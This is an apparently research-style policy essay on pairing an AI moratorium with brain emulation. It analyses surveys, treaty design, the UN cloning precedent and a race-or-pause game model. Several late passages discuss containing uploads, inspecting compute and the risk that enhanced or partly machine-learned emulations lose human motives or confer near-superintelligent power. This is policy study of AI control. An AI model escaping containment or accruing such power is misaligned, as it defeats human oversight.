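| Running the emulation | None specific to it | Probably not, since no human nervous system is involved |
| Making the upload more intelligent | Limits on enhancement | Only if an upload counts as a person |
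| Putting the upload to work | Workers can opt out at any time | Only if an upload counts as a worker |

The enhancement provisions matter most for the plan because they became stricter during the negotiations. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* (2024) had one paragraph on enhancement, which mainly asked states to ensure that their rules respected human rights and did not increase inequality. Commenting on the draft, Bulgaria (2024) called for caution and regulation on enhancement and complained of an "almost unreasonable hope" in some of the wording. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* reports that the adopted text asks states to prohibit both pressure on people to enhance themselves and enhancement that undermines dignity, identity or equal opportunity.

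A government that disliked uploading could cite the word "identity" in the recommendation and argue that a procedure which leaves people unsure whether they have survived clearly undermines it. A government that favoured uploading could reply that volunteers were free to take that risk, since the recommendation also protects people's right to decide about their own nervous systems. The recommendation's negotiators did not settle either point.

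The text is clearer about priorities. According to Inside Privacy's summary, resources should go to neurotechnology that benefits the most people. Spending tens of billions of dollars to enhance a few uploaded researchers seems to do the opposite. Supporters could answer that everyone benefits if those researchers prevent a catastrophe, but they would first have to persuade governments of the danger.

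Data rights could also have strange results for uploads. The 2024 draft included a right to have neural data deleted, and courts can enforce such a right where national law provides it. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data. But an uploaded person would need the stored data to keep running. Lawmakers would need to decide whether an upload could demand its own deletion, and whether the dead person's family could.

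The recommendation will have even less influence on the United States, which announced in 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026. American officials still discuss brain data at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that does not include China. According to LaCasse's *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues*, the OECD's new paper on the subject concentrates on privacy and on the safe use of data for research and business.

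## Do people who want AI halted also accept uploading?

Most people who want AI halted probably don't accept uploading, although nobody seems to have published a count of people who hold both views. One American survey from 2023 that asked about each suggests that perhaps a quarter of adults both supported a pause and did not object to uploading. No comparable survey seems to exist for Europe or China.

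### How little separate polls reveal

Suppose that 64% of a country's adults support an AI pause and 30% approve of uploading. The share who hold both views could be anywhere from 0% to 30%. It is 30% if everyone who approves of uploading also supports the pause, and 0% if they are all among the 36% of adults who don't support it.

If a share *a* of people supports a pause and a share *b* approves of uploading, the share holding both views lies between max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) and min(*a*, *b*). If the two attitudes are unrelated, it is *a* × *b*, or about 19% in this example.

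The 30% is invented for the example. The 64% comes from the AP-NORC poll, which asked whether AI was developing too quickly and did not mention a pause. That matters because in the 2023 survey 49% said AI development was too fast and 69% supported a pause, so at least 20% supported a pause without saying it was too fast.

Separate polls also recruit different people. Much of the research on uploading uses paid volunteers from Prolific, while most polls on AI policy try to match the national population. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared how 1,510 Americans from Prolific and 1,099 from a nationally representative sample answered the same questions in late 2024. The two groups differed significantly on 82% of the questions. In the Prolific group, 64% had held a conversation with an AI, compared with 29% of the representative group,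 and 36% were not religious, compared with 22%. Prolific users also saw less risk in AI. Differences in age, income, politics and experience of AI did not reliably explain the gaps between the two groups' answers.

Combining a pause figure from a national poll with an uploading figure from Prolific would mix two populations. It would probably overstate the overlap, because religious people tend to approve of uploading less and are less common on Prolific.

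### A survey that asked about both

The 2023 survey supplemented the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute, a US research group, uses to track opinion on AI that might have feelings. For the supplement, 1,099 American adults answered questions between May and July. According to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 69% of them supported a six-month pause on AI development and 59% opposed uploading human minds to computers.

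That leaves at most 41% who did not oppose uploading, some of whom were presumably neutral. By the same formula, between 10% and 41% of Americans supported the pause without opposing uploading. If the two attitudes were unrelated, the share would be 28%. At least 28% both supported the pause and opposed uploading.

Extreme overlaps are unlikely. If *a* and *b* are the shares of people who hold each attitude and *r* is the correlation between the two, the overlap is *ab* + *r*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)). An overlap of only 10% would need a correlation of about −0.8, far stronger than most links between attitudes in this field. A more typical correlation of −0.2 would put the overlap at 24%.

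Opposition to uploading was firmer in the AIMS supplement than in Brewer and Cuddy's survey the following year, where the average American was only slightly below neutral. The supplement asked many questions about the dangers of AI, including human extinction, which may have made people warier of anything involving minds and computers. Some respondents also seem to have agreed with whatever statement they read. In the supplement, 71% agreed with a statement supporting regulation that slows AI and 37% agreed with one opposing it, so at least 8% agreed with both.

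Another result is worse for the plan of pausing AI to make people smarter. In the same survey, 71% supported a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans", so at most 29% could have supported the pause without also wanting that ban. But the survey did not define the phrase. Many respondents may have pictured soldiers with computers in their heads, and someone could object to those while accepting a smarter upload that contained no AI.

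The AIMS data are public, so a researcher could count the people who gave each combination of answers. That would show how many Americans both supported a pause and accepted uploading in 2023, when the pause in the news was for six months. Support for a pause lasting decades might come from different people.

### Do the same people like both ideas?

Comparing the traits associated with each attitude gives a rough check on whether the overlap is likely to be above or below 28%. The best evidence on the AI side is *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, a 2025 study by Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues that uses the AIMS supplement. It has one combined score for supporting bans and another for supporting slowing AI, and it estimates how each varies with people's backgrounds, trust in various institutions and perceptions of risk.

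The table compares these results with what Laakasuo and colleagues found about approval of the scientist who uploads himself. No trait was measured in exactly the same way on both sides.

| Trait | Support for slowing or banning AI | Approval of uploading | Opposite directions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older age | Higher | Lower | Yes |
| Being a woman | Higher | Lower in Finland, no clear difference in the US sample | In part |
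| Religiosity | Not in the analysis | Lower, with weaker evidence in Finland | Unknown |
| Familiarity with science fiction | Slightly lower for slowing, no clear link for bans | Higher | Probably |
| Trust in AI technology | Much lower | Not measured | Unknown |
| Seeing AI as a risk | Much higher | Not measured | Unknown |

Age is the clearest case. Older Americans were keener to slow AI, and older people in both countries approved of uploading less.

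Interest in science fiction may explain much of the difference between men and women. In the second Finnish library sample, women rated the scientist 0.61 points lower than men on the seven-point scale. Once the researchers accounted for interest in science fiction, the gap fell to 0.29 points and was no longer statistically significant. The nearest measure in the AI research combines how often people use AI with how often they read or watch anything about it, from news to films. People with more exposure were less keen to slow AI, but this link disappeared once the analysis included trust.

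The missing data on religion are frustrating, because religion is among the better-studied influences on acceptance of uploading. The study by Bullock and colleagues did include political outlook, and found that conservatives were somewhat more favourable to bans but no more favourable to slowing AI. Political outlook is a poor substitute for religion, since many people are religious or conservative but not both.

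Background traits have little effect on the overlap. In the American analysis, all the traits together explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in support for slowing or banning AI. Age and sex explained 3% of the variation in approval of uploading in Laakasuo's American sample and about 12% in the Finnish libraries. Even if these traits pushed the two attitudes in exactly opposite directions, they would create a correlation of only about −0.1 between them, which would lower the overlap from 28% to 26%.

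Trust and perceived risk could matter much more. The American analysis explained 46% of the variation in support for bans when it included them. Two people who differed by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers are spread) in how risky they found AI differed by about 0.6 standard deviations in their support for bans. People who trusted AI technology were much less supportive. If trust in AI also makes people comfortable with uploading, which seems likely, supporters of a pause will tend to be the people who like uploading least. No study seems to have tested this.

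People who trusted the government more were less supportive of slowing AI overall, apparently because they also tended to trust AI companies and their products. Among people with similar trust in the companies and products, those who trusted the government more were slightly more supportive of slowing AI. A state-run emulation programme under a moratorium would appeal most to people who trust officials but not AI companies, which is an uncommon combination (the correlation between the two kinds of trust was 0.68).

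Many people on LessWrong, an online forum devoted to clear thinking that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, fear AI, and many are also interested in uploading. Laakasuo and colleagues knew of the forum's interest in uploading and tested whether people who enjoy analytical thinking approve of it more. They found this link in the American sample, but it disappeared after they accounted for concern about purity. In the wider public, people who spend more time with AI and stories about it are, if anything, less keen to slow it down. The campaigners who want a halt followed by uploading are therefore a poor guide to whether other people find the two ideas natural together.

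### Might Europe or China be different?

Lundgren and Tallberg looked at who supports regulating AI across their seven countries. As in the American study, support rose with age and with how risky people thought AI was. But support did not differ between men and women, and trust in technology firms made no clear difference. Regulation is milder than a slowdown or a ban, so the two studies don't contradict each other. The seven-country result pools all respondents, so it can't show whether older and younger people differ in China as they do in the United States.

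European evidence on uploading comes mainly from Finland, where religion seemed to matter less once the analysis included moral values. If religious Finns were keener on an AI pause, that would probably reduce the overlap between supporting a pause and accepting uploading less than it would in the United States. Finnish women approved of uploading less than men did, but there seems to be no study of whether they are also keener to slow AI.

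Weak support for a pause limits the overlap in China. Corvino and Li surveyed students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, and about 35% supported one. Even if a hypothetical 60% of all the students surveyed approved of uploading, at most about 35% could hold both views. If the two attitudes were unrelated, the expected overlap would be about 21%.

We can only guess which Chinese people would support both a pause and uploading. In the 2023 Chinese survey, people who worked on large AI models were less favourable to a pause than people in healthcare. If technical workers are also the most open to uploading, China would have the same problem as the United States. But healthcare workers, whom nobody has asked about emulation, might welcome it as a route to new treatments.

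### Would opposition to sentient AI extend to emulations?

Some objections to AI also apply to emulations. One is that AI might become sentient, meaning able to feel pleasure or pain. Bullock and colleagues studied support for three bans, and the ban on sentient AI had slightly more support than the bans on smarter-than-human AI and on the data centres to train it. In the AIMS supplement, 70% supported a global ban on developing sentient AI.

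A second study found much less support for a ban. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 American adults and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The survey defined subjective experience as having one's own point of view, from which one can see, hear or feel pain. Each person rated seven statements, chosen at random from 14, about what developers and governments should do and how dangerous or beneficial AI with subjective experience would be.

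| View of AI with subjective experience | Public: agree | Public: disagree | Researchers: agree | Researchers: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers should never choose to build it | 41% | 31% | 17% | 59% |
| Governments should ban it | 31% | 41% | – | 66% |
| It would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without such experience | 59% | 14% | 46% | 25% |

Many people who thought such systems were dangerous evidently did not want governments to ban them, but two-thirds of the public wanted governments to regulate them immediately.

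The gap between 70% and 31% is too large to be sampling error. It may come partly from the definition, since "subjective experience" sounds less threatening than "sentience in robots/AIs". The surrounding questions may also matter. In the main 2023 AIMS survey, 62% favoured a ban on sentient AI, 8 points less than in the supplement, which had many questions about risk. Public opinion on this subject is probably too unsettled for any single percentage to be very informative.

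On a literal reading, the AIMS respondents who wanted to ban sentient AI also opposed emulations. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) shows that respondents to the main survey were told that "robots/AIs" included virtual copies of human brains. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger's argument for a ban also applies to emulations. He wants a moratorium until 2050 on research that could create artificial feelings, because it might create new kinds of suffering. An emulation accurate enough to do useful research might well be accurate enough to suffer, and early ones would probably contain errors that nobody knew how to fix.

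However, few people probably kept that definition in mind. Most were probably imagining a robot or chatbot that becomes sentient, whereas an upload would start with a person's memories and attachments. If people fear sentient AI because its motives would be alien, they have less reason to fear an upload. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* also reports that, of the kinds of AI in the survey, people felt the most moral concern for exact digital copies of human brains. That concern might lead them to protect uploads, but it could equally make them want to prevent anyone from creating one.

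The AIMS supplement contains some direct evidence that the two objections are separate. 70% of respondents wanted to ban sentient AI and 59% opposed uploading, so at least 11% wanted the ban without opposing uploading. But between 29% and 59% held both objections.

Whether people who want AI halted also accept uploading may depend largely on whether they think an upload is the person who died. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) cites a survey of people interested in cryonics, about half of whom felt that an emulation of them would be them in the ways that matter. It also cites a survey that asked philosophers about an imaginary teletransporter, which destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. About 40% said that the traveller dies and 35% that the traveller survives. Someone who thinks the traveller survives might see a ban on emulation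 as withholding a treatment from dying people, while someone who thinks the traveller dies has less reason to distinguish an upload from any other sentient machine.

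## Would governments accept emulation as the purpose of a moratorium?

Governments would probably not accept emulation as the sole purpose of a moratorium. If they ever agreed to halt AI, they could more easily sign a treaty that allows brain emulation and counts it as one possible way to end the halt. Neither the American nor the Chinese government currently supports any halt, so the treaty's wording matters only if their positions change.

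### Getting a treaty accepted at home

Leaders who negotiate a treaty have to bargain with foreign governments and with their own legislators, officials and interest groups at the same time. Putnam (1988) called this a two-level game. A leader who fails to satisfy the domestic groups may lose office.

Putnam uses "ratification" to mean any domestic decision that a government needs in order to endorse or carry out an agreement. It can be a formal vote, such as the two-thirds majority a treaty needs in the US Senate, but it need not be democratic. In 1930, for example, the Japanese military had a special role in ratifying a naval treaty. In China, the party leadership, the ministries and the army would have to go along with a halt.

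A government's win-set is the set of agreements it could get accepted at home. A moratorium has to fall within the win-set of every government that must join, so agreement is more likely when the win-sets are large. Before the Falklands War, Britain and Argentina reached several tentative agreements, but one government or the other rejected each for domestic reasons.

Every party has to ratify the same text, so senators who disliked a clause about uploading could not remove it without reopening the talks. They would have to choose between this treaty and no treaty. A senator who finds uploading repugnant might still vote yes out of fear of superintelligence. A controversial purpose therefore loses a treaty the fewest votes when that fear is greatest.

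In its simplest form, Putnam's theory assumes that negotiators have no preferences of their own. Milne (2011) used archives on the Vietnam War talks to challenge the theory in *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations*. With AI, the negotiators' own views matter. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but Trump rejects a slowdown, and a president can keep a treaty from reaching the Senate.

### Three ways to write the treaty

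A moratorium's purpose clause states what the moratorium is for and what would end it. Negotiators could include emulation in the clause, list it as one option among several, or leave the clause out.

| Design | What governments would agree | When the halt would end |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation as the purpose | To stop AI so that scientists can emulate human brains | When emulated people are ready to take over AI safety research |
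| Emulation as one way out | To stop AI until it is safe, while allowing emulation, biological enhancement and ordinary safety research | When any of these passes an agreed test |
| No stated purpose | To stop AI | When governments decide to end it |

Making emulation the only purpose of a moratorium is risky even for people who like the idea. If scientists found that they could not emulate a human brain, governments would have to choose between a permanent halt and abandoning the treaty's terms. Listing several alternative conditions for ending the moratorium avoids this problem.

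Leaving the purpose out of a treaty isn't quite neutral, because the treaty's definition of AI could still determine whether emulation is allowed. MIRI's draft treaty defines AI so broadly that the definition seems to cover an emulated human. A treaty like that would ban emulation without mentioning it, while one with a narrower definition would permit it. Either way, people who cared about uploading would notice and ask for a clause.

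### Can governments agree for different reasons?

People often accept the same rule for different reasons. In the 1990s, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called these incompletely theorized agreements. In one of his examples, people support a law protecting endangered species without agreeing on why: some think humans have duties to nature, others worry that ecosystems might collapse, and others think an obscure plant might contain a useful drug.

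Diplomats have used the same method. Arsanjani (2006), in *Negotiating the UN Declaration on Human Cloning*, describes how they wrote the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. Brazil wanted it to say that God created human beings in his image. China's representative objected that his people had other traditions and that he had not asked to include them. The final text names no source for human rights. Eleanor Roosevelt, who believed that they came from God, said the wording "left it to each of us to put in our own reason". No country voted against the declaration, though eight abstained.

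The United States and China have already made one small agreement about AI without needing a common view of what AI is for. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons, as MIRI notes in its collection of Chinese statements.

Governments could likewise agree to a moratorium for different reasons. One might fear human extinction, another unemployment and another a threat to its own rule. But unlike the nuclear rule and the human rights declaration, a moratorium is meant to be temporary. A government that wanted time for emulation would consider the moratorium's purpose fulfilled when the uploads were ready. A government worried about jobs would see no reason to resume AI development at that point, and one that feared for its own power might prefer never to resume it.

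The ban on commercial whaling shows what can happen when governments support a moratorium for different reasons. In 1982, the members of the International Whaling Commission voted to stop commercial whaling and to reconsider by 1990. Some wanted whale numbers to recover so that hunting could resume, while others had come to oppose whaling altogether. Scientists later worked out a method for setting safe catch limits, but the opponents still refused to lift the ban. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling. The disagreement about purpose did little to prevent the ban, but it made ending the ban by consent almost impossible.

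The best-known published proposals for halting AI could lead to the same dispute. Neither the conditions in the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence nor those that Scher and colleagues suggest for MIRI's treaty involve emulation or include a date or a measurable test.

The rule for what happens when governments disagree may therefore matter more than the stated conditions. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China could each veto the council's decisions. If that veto covered the decision to resume AI development, either government could prolong the halt indefinitely. If the halt instead expired unless both governments renewed it every few years, either could end it by refusing.

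A fixed term with renewals would let each government keep its own reasons for the halt. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. But a halt meant to allow time for emulation would need several renewals. Suppose each term lasts ten years and there is an 80% chance that all the governments agree to each renewal. The chance of the halt lasting thirty years, long enough if emulation arrives by Schons's optimistic date, is 64%. The chance of it lasting seventy years, near the pessimistic end of the range, is about 26%.

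### What if five governments have to agree?

Suppose that a moratorium needs five governments and that each is 80% likely to accept a particular text. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five accept is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If each is only 60% likely to accept, the chance falls to about 8%. For a 50% chance that all five accept, each government would have to be about 87% likely to accept. These probabilities are invented, since nobody can estimate the real ones.

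Assuming that the five governments would decide independently is unrealistic, because a serious AI disaster could frighten all of them at once, and Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands would probably follow the United States. In a simple model, the governments all make the same decision with probability *c* and decide independently otherwise. If each accepts with probability *p*, the chance that all five accept is *cp* + (1 − *c*)*p*⁵. When *c* is 0.5, that chance is 56% if each government is 80% likely to accept, and 34% if each is 60% likely.

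The same terms can also lead one government to accept and another to refuse. A clause that pleased the country ahead in brain research might alarm its rival for that reason. In the worst case, each of the five governments would refuse in a different fifth of the possible circumstances. The five would then never all accept, even though each was 80% likely to.

A stated purpose could also make governments more willing to accept a moratorium, because it gives the halt an end point. Suppose that each of the five governments is 70% likely to accept a treaty with no stated purpose. If they decide independently, the chance that all five accept is 0.17. Now suppose that adding emulation as the purpose raises four of them to 80%. The joint chance still falls if the fifth government drops below about 41%. At 35%, for instance, it would be 0.14, even though average support would have risen from 70%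 to 71%. Adding emulation could therefore make the treaty less likely to pass even if most governments favored it.

### The cloning treaty that failed

The failed UN treaty on human cloning is a useful precedent. Governments agreed on the main point, that reproductive cloning (which produces a baby) should be banned, but they could not write a treaty because they disagreed about therapeutic cloning. In therapeutic cloning, scientists create an embryo and take stem cells from it for research or treatment, which destroys the embryo.

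The United States was among the governments that wanted to ban both reproductive and research cloning. According to *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017), these governments worried that banning only reproductive cloning would implicitly endorse research cloning. Arsanjani reports that ten countries that had sponsored the original French and German proposal, which covered only reproductive cloning, later opposed that narrow approach.

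Negotiators tried to leave the disagreement unresolved, for example by suggesting that each country define "human beings" in its own law, as a European agreement on cloning had done. Supporters of a full ban refused. In November 2003 the UN's legal committee voted 80 to 79 to put off the question for two years, on a motion from Iran on behalf of the Islamic countries, according to a United Nations press release. Talks resumed in 2004, and the committee gave up on a treaty and turned to a non-binding declaration.

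The declaration asks countries to ban every kind of human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and the protection of life. A Belgian amendment that would have clearly prohibited reproductive cloning and left more room for research lost by 55 votes to 52. On 8 March 2005 the General Assembly adopted the declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions (United Nations (2005) resolution 59/280). Another 36 members were absent, so fewer than half of all members voted for it.

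The table shows how the governments that matter most to an AI moratorium voted. It leaves out Taiwan, which is not a UN member.

| Vote on the cloning declaration | Governments |
|---|---|
| For | United States, Germany, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates |
| Against | China, Britain, France, India, Japan, Netherlands, South Korea |
| Did not vote | Russia, which said afterwards that it had meant to vote for |

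The United States and China were on opposite sides. Of the European Union's 25 members at the time, 10 voted for the declaration and 14 against. Greece missed the vote and later said it would have voted against.

The United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005) summarizes how governments explained their positions after the earlier committee vote. China opposed reproductive cloning but would not accept vague wording that could be read as banning therapeutic cloning. South Korea argued that "human life" means different things in different cultures. Canada voted against the declaration although it already prohibited every form of cloning at home, partly because it thought the vote had deepened the divisions.

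The American delegate welcomed the text as a call to ban all human cloning. The Russian delegate also voted for it, but hoped that countries would allow therapeutic cloning within limits. Both countries could vote for the text only because its vague wording didn't settle what countries should do. Governments could agree on "human dignity" as a principle while still disagreeing about the research. Sunstein distinguishes this from agreeing on a rule for different reasons. Britain's ambassador told VOA, the American broadcaster, that his country would remain "open for business" in stem cell work.

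Of the 37 governments that abstained, 18 belonged to the Organization of the Islamic Conference, according to Baptist Press. Arsanjani explains that abstaining kept them on good terms with powerful countries on both sides. They also wanted a separate treaty on nuclear terrorism to pass by consensus, so insisting on consensus here helped them.

Domestic politics narrowed the win-sets (the agreements each government could get approved at home), much as Putnam's theory predicts. In the United States, a full ban was a Republican position and stem cells had become an election issue, so American negotiators had little room to compromise. Spain stopped sponsoring the full ban after a socialist government took office. Germany had helped propose the narrow ban but stopped sponsoring it as opinion at home became more conservative.

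UNESCO tried again in 2008, when its working group recommended a binding ban on reproductive cloning. The group changed its mind in 2009 and recommended a ban again in 2010. Member states still saw no chance of agreement, and UNESCO dropped the idea in 2011. By 2015 member states were more favourable to the idea, but Langlois found no practical progress. The chair of UNESCO's bioethics committee thought consensus on a ban would always be impossible because the dispute was really about the moral status of the embryo. Langlois is more hopeful and suggests a wider range of people could make progress by sharing knowledge and testing what is feasible, instead of bargaining over national interests.

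### Where the comparison breaks down

A country loses little if its neighbours clone embryos, so governments could let the treaty fail and keep their own laws. But one country's refusal to join a moratorium on superintelligence could endanger everyone, so governments that believed in the danger would have much more reason to compromise. They would also have more reason to cheat, since secret AI work could bring enormous power.

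A moratorium would also need far fewer signatures. The UN was seeking wording that 191 members could accept, whereas about a dozen governments control most of what matters for advanced AI. Emulation has fewer organized supporters and opponents than stem cell research had in 2004, when patients were waiting for treatments and scientists were already destroying embryos. A clause about a technology that is decades away might attract little attention.

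In another respect, the cloning case makes a moratorium look too easy, because every government already agreed that cloning babies was wrong. Governments have no such agreement on building superintelligence, and adding a dispute about uploading could only make one harder to reach.

### Why emulation might attract governments

The best argument for naming emulation as the purpose is that it sets a condition for ending the moratorium. Without one, officials would be asking companies and armed forces to give up advanced AI indefinitely. A working emulation is also a definite event, whereas people could keep disagreeing about whether AI had become safe. But somebody would still have to certify that an upload was faithful and sane. The condition would also be met in the late 2040s at the earliest, which would offer little reassurance to a president who leaves office in two years.

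Better maps of the brain could help researchers understand Alzheimer's disease or epilepsy long before anyone emulated a person, so health ministries, universities and patients' groups would have a reason to support the work. These medical benefits are a good argument for permitting emulation research under a moratorium, but not for making emulation its purpose, since governments can pay for brain research without halting AI.

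A shared project might also build trust. The ITER fusion reactor in France belongs jointly to the European Union, the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan and South Korea, and the partnership has survived years of bad relations between its members. Scientists from rival countries working in one laboratory would find it harder to hide a breakthrough. But ITER's builders once hoped to start operating it in 2016 and now expect to do so in 2034. A similar delay in emulation would make the AI halt last much longer than governments had been told.

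### Why it might put them off

Governments might fear that a rival would upload people first. A state that could copy loyal uploads and make them more intelligent would have something close to the superintelligence it had promised not to build. A treaty could require joint control of the facilities and everyone's consent before any enhancement. The first emulations should also be easy to contain, because each would run slowly and need about 20,000 graphics processors. Containment would become harder as computers improved, which is a serious problem for a halt lasting decades.

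Emulation research could also speed up AI. To emulate a person who can think and learn, scientists have to discover how neurons change with experience. They would almost certainly understand useful parts of this long before they could emulate a whole mind, and AI developers could use what they learned. A programme that stopped halfway might therefore advance AI without producing any uploads.

This danger would be greatest if the halt collapsed, because the knowledge would remain. Scientists might also be tempted to fill the gaps in their models with machine learning. The result could be a capable system that was only partly human and might not keep human motives.

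Neuroscience has contributed fairly little to recent AI. Studies of the visual cortex partly inspired convolutional networks, which developers long used to recognize images, but transformers, the design behind today's language models, came mainly from engineering. This history may be a poor guide to the future, though, because nobody has yet worked out the brain's learning rules. The risk also varies between kinds of research. A wiring map alone reveals much less about learning than a model that can form memories. Governments could permit mapping freely and restrict the rest, but an emulation that couldn't learn would be of little use as an AI safety researcher. Keeping the sensitive results secret would also undermine the trust that a shared project is supposed to build.

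Inspectors would also need to check what processors were running, not just count them. If 20,000 processors each performed 5 × 10¹³ useful operations per second, they would pass 10²⁴ operations, the limit on AI training in MIRI's draft, in about twelve days. An exemption for emulation would therefore have to cover the kind of computing that the treaty exists to control.

The legal status of uploads is another difficulty. An inspector who orders an upload deleted may be ordering a killing if the upload is legally a person, but if it is software, it may be a prohibited AI. Governments could postpone the question by allowing research on animals and on parts of the human brain, and requiring a new decision before anyone runs a whole human mind. This would be a sensible compromise for a treaty signed now, but it would no longer guarantee an exit from the moratorium, which removes much of the reason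 for naming emulation as the purpose.

Religious objections are easier to meet if a treaty lets each country decide whether to do emulation research. A government that regards uploading as an affront to human nature could ban it at home and still join the moratorium. But countries that opposed therapeutic cloning rejected a similar arrangement for cloning, because they thought tolerating the research abroad meant approving of it. Leaving the choice to each country would work only if religious governments feared superintelligence more than they disliked uploading.

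### Could self-interest be enough?

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that stopping could be in a country's interest, which critics of a moratorium often deny. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. Building superintelligence safely before the rival is worth 1. Losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so a loser gets nothing if *W* is 1. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that costs both states *C*. When the rival pauses, a state does better to pause as well if

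*C* ≥ [*W* / (1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *L* − 1.

Here *s* is the chance that racing stays safe (0.85), *L* is the state's chance of losing if both make the same choice, and *B* measures the head start that racing gives over a rival that pauses.

For two evenly matched enemies who are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible, the formulas give two thresholds, about 1.6 and 8.9, for how many times as bad a catastrophe would be as a safe victory would be good. Below 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause, and races if it doesn't. Above 8.9, each pauses even if its rival races. When one state is well ahead, there can also be a range in which the leader pauses and the other races to catch up.

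Anyone who thinks superintelligence could cause human extinction might put *C* far above 8.9, so the model shows that a halt can be rational. It is much less useful for predicting whether one will happen.

The size of the head start depends on how dangerous racing is, because Roussel and colleagues set *B* equal to (1 − *s*) divided by a measure of uncertainty, and that measure is 0.1 in this example. In the model, lowering the risk a leader perceives from 15% to 1% also makes the head start much smaller, and the first threshold rises only to about 3.8. But a leader can easily believe that racing is both safe and fast. Keeping the original head start while lowering the risk to 1% raises the threshold to about 38. Trump, who has said that the dangers will not happen, seems closer to this second case. Inspections would do little to persuade a government that isn't frightened, though they could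 help two frightened governments trust each other.

Pausing is also unrealistically attractive in the model. It removes all risk of catastrophe, one of the states still ends up with superintelligence, and the states lose nothing by waiting twenty or fifty years. Roussel and colleagues therefore assume that the safety problem will be solved during the pause, which is what supporters of emulation hope uploaded researchers would achieve. A government that doubted this would have less to gain from stopping than the formula suggests.

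The model leaves out domestic politics, as Roussel and colleagues acknowledge, so it covers only the international level of Putnam's two-level game. They also expect that adding more states would make a stable halt harder. They concede that competition still dominates, but they see leaders taking the danger more seriously. Their evidence includes President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

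In the model, reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 halves the first threshold, from about 1.6 to 0.8. A joint emulation project that shared its results might reduce this advantage, since no country would expect to be left behind when the halt ended. Separate national projects could increase it by creating a second race.

### The United States, China, the European Union and Japan

Emulation would probably be hardest to accept as a stated purpose in the United States. Thirty-four senators could block a treaty, and naming emulation as its purpose would give religious conservatives and populists a reason to join those who already oppose international control of AI. American negotiators helped to prevent a cloning treaty rather than accept one that allowed research they considered immoral. A treaty with no stated purpose would avoid that dispute, though companies would object to a halt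 with no clear end. Allowing medical brain research and reviewing the treaty every few years might make it acceptable to both companies and opponents of emulation.

Chinese officials might more easily accept emulation as one way out of a moratorium. They do not have to worry about a religious lobby, and in 2005 they wanted each country to regulate research according to its own ethical, moral, cultural and religious principles. They would worry most about an American lead, especially since private American companies are openly pursuing emulation. An equal share in the research would matter more to them than the wording of its purpose. They would have little reason to make emulation a moratorium's sole purpose, since none of their published plans treats it as a national goal.

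The European Union would struggle to agree on a position. Treaties that go beyond the EU's own powers usually need ratification by every member state, so one parliament could hold up a clause on uploading. Members that voted for the cloning declaration, such as Poland, Italy and Ireland, might also object to uploading. The halt would depend more on the Netherlands than on the rest of the EU because the Netherlands makes chipmaking machines. The Dutch government opposed the cloning declaration and would probably tolerate emulation research, so a text that let each country decide would suit it.

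Japan looks the most receptive of the four. It voted against the cloning declaration after deciding in 2004 to let scientists create cloned human embryos for research under strict conditions. It also has an official goal of enhancing people's minds, and its government could present emulation as an extension of that goal. But Japan relies on the United States for its defence, so it would be unlikely to insist on a purpose clause that the Senate might reject.
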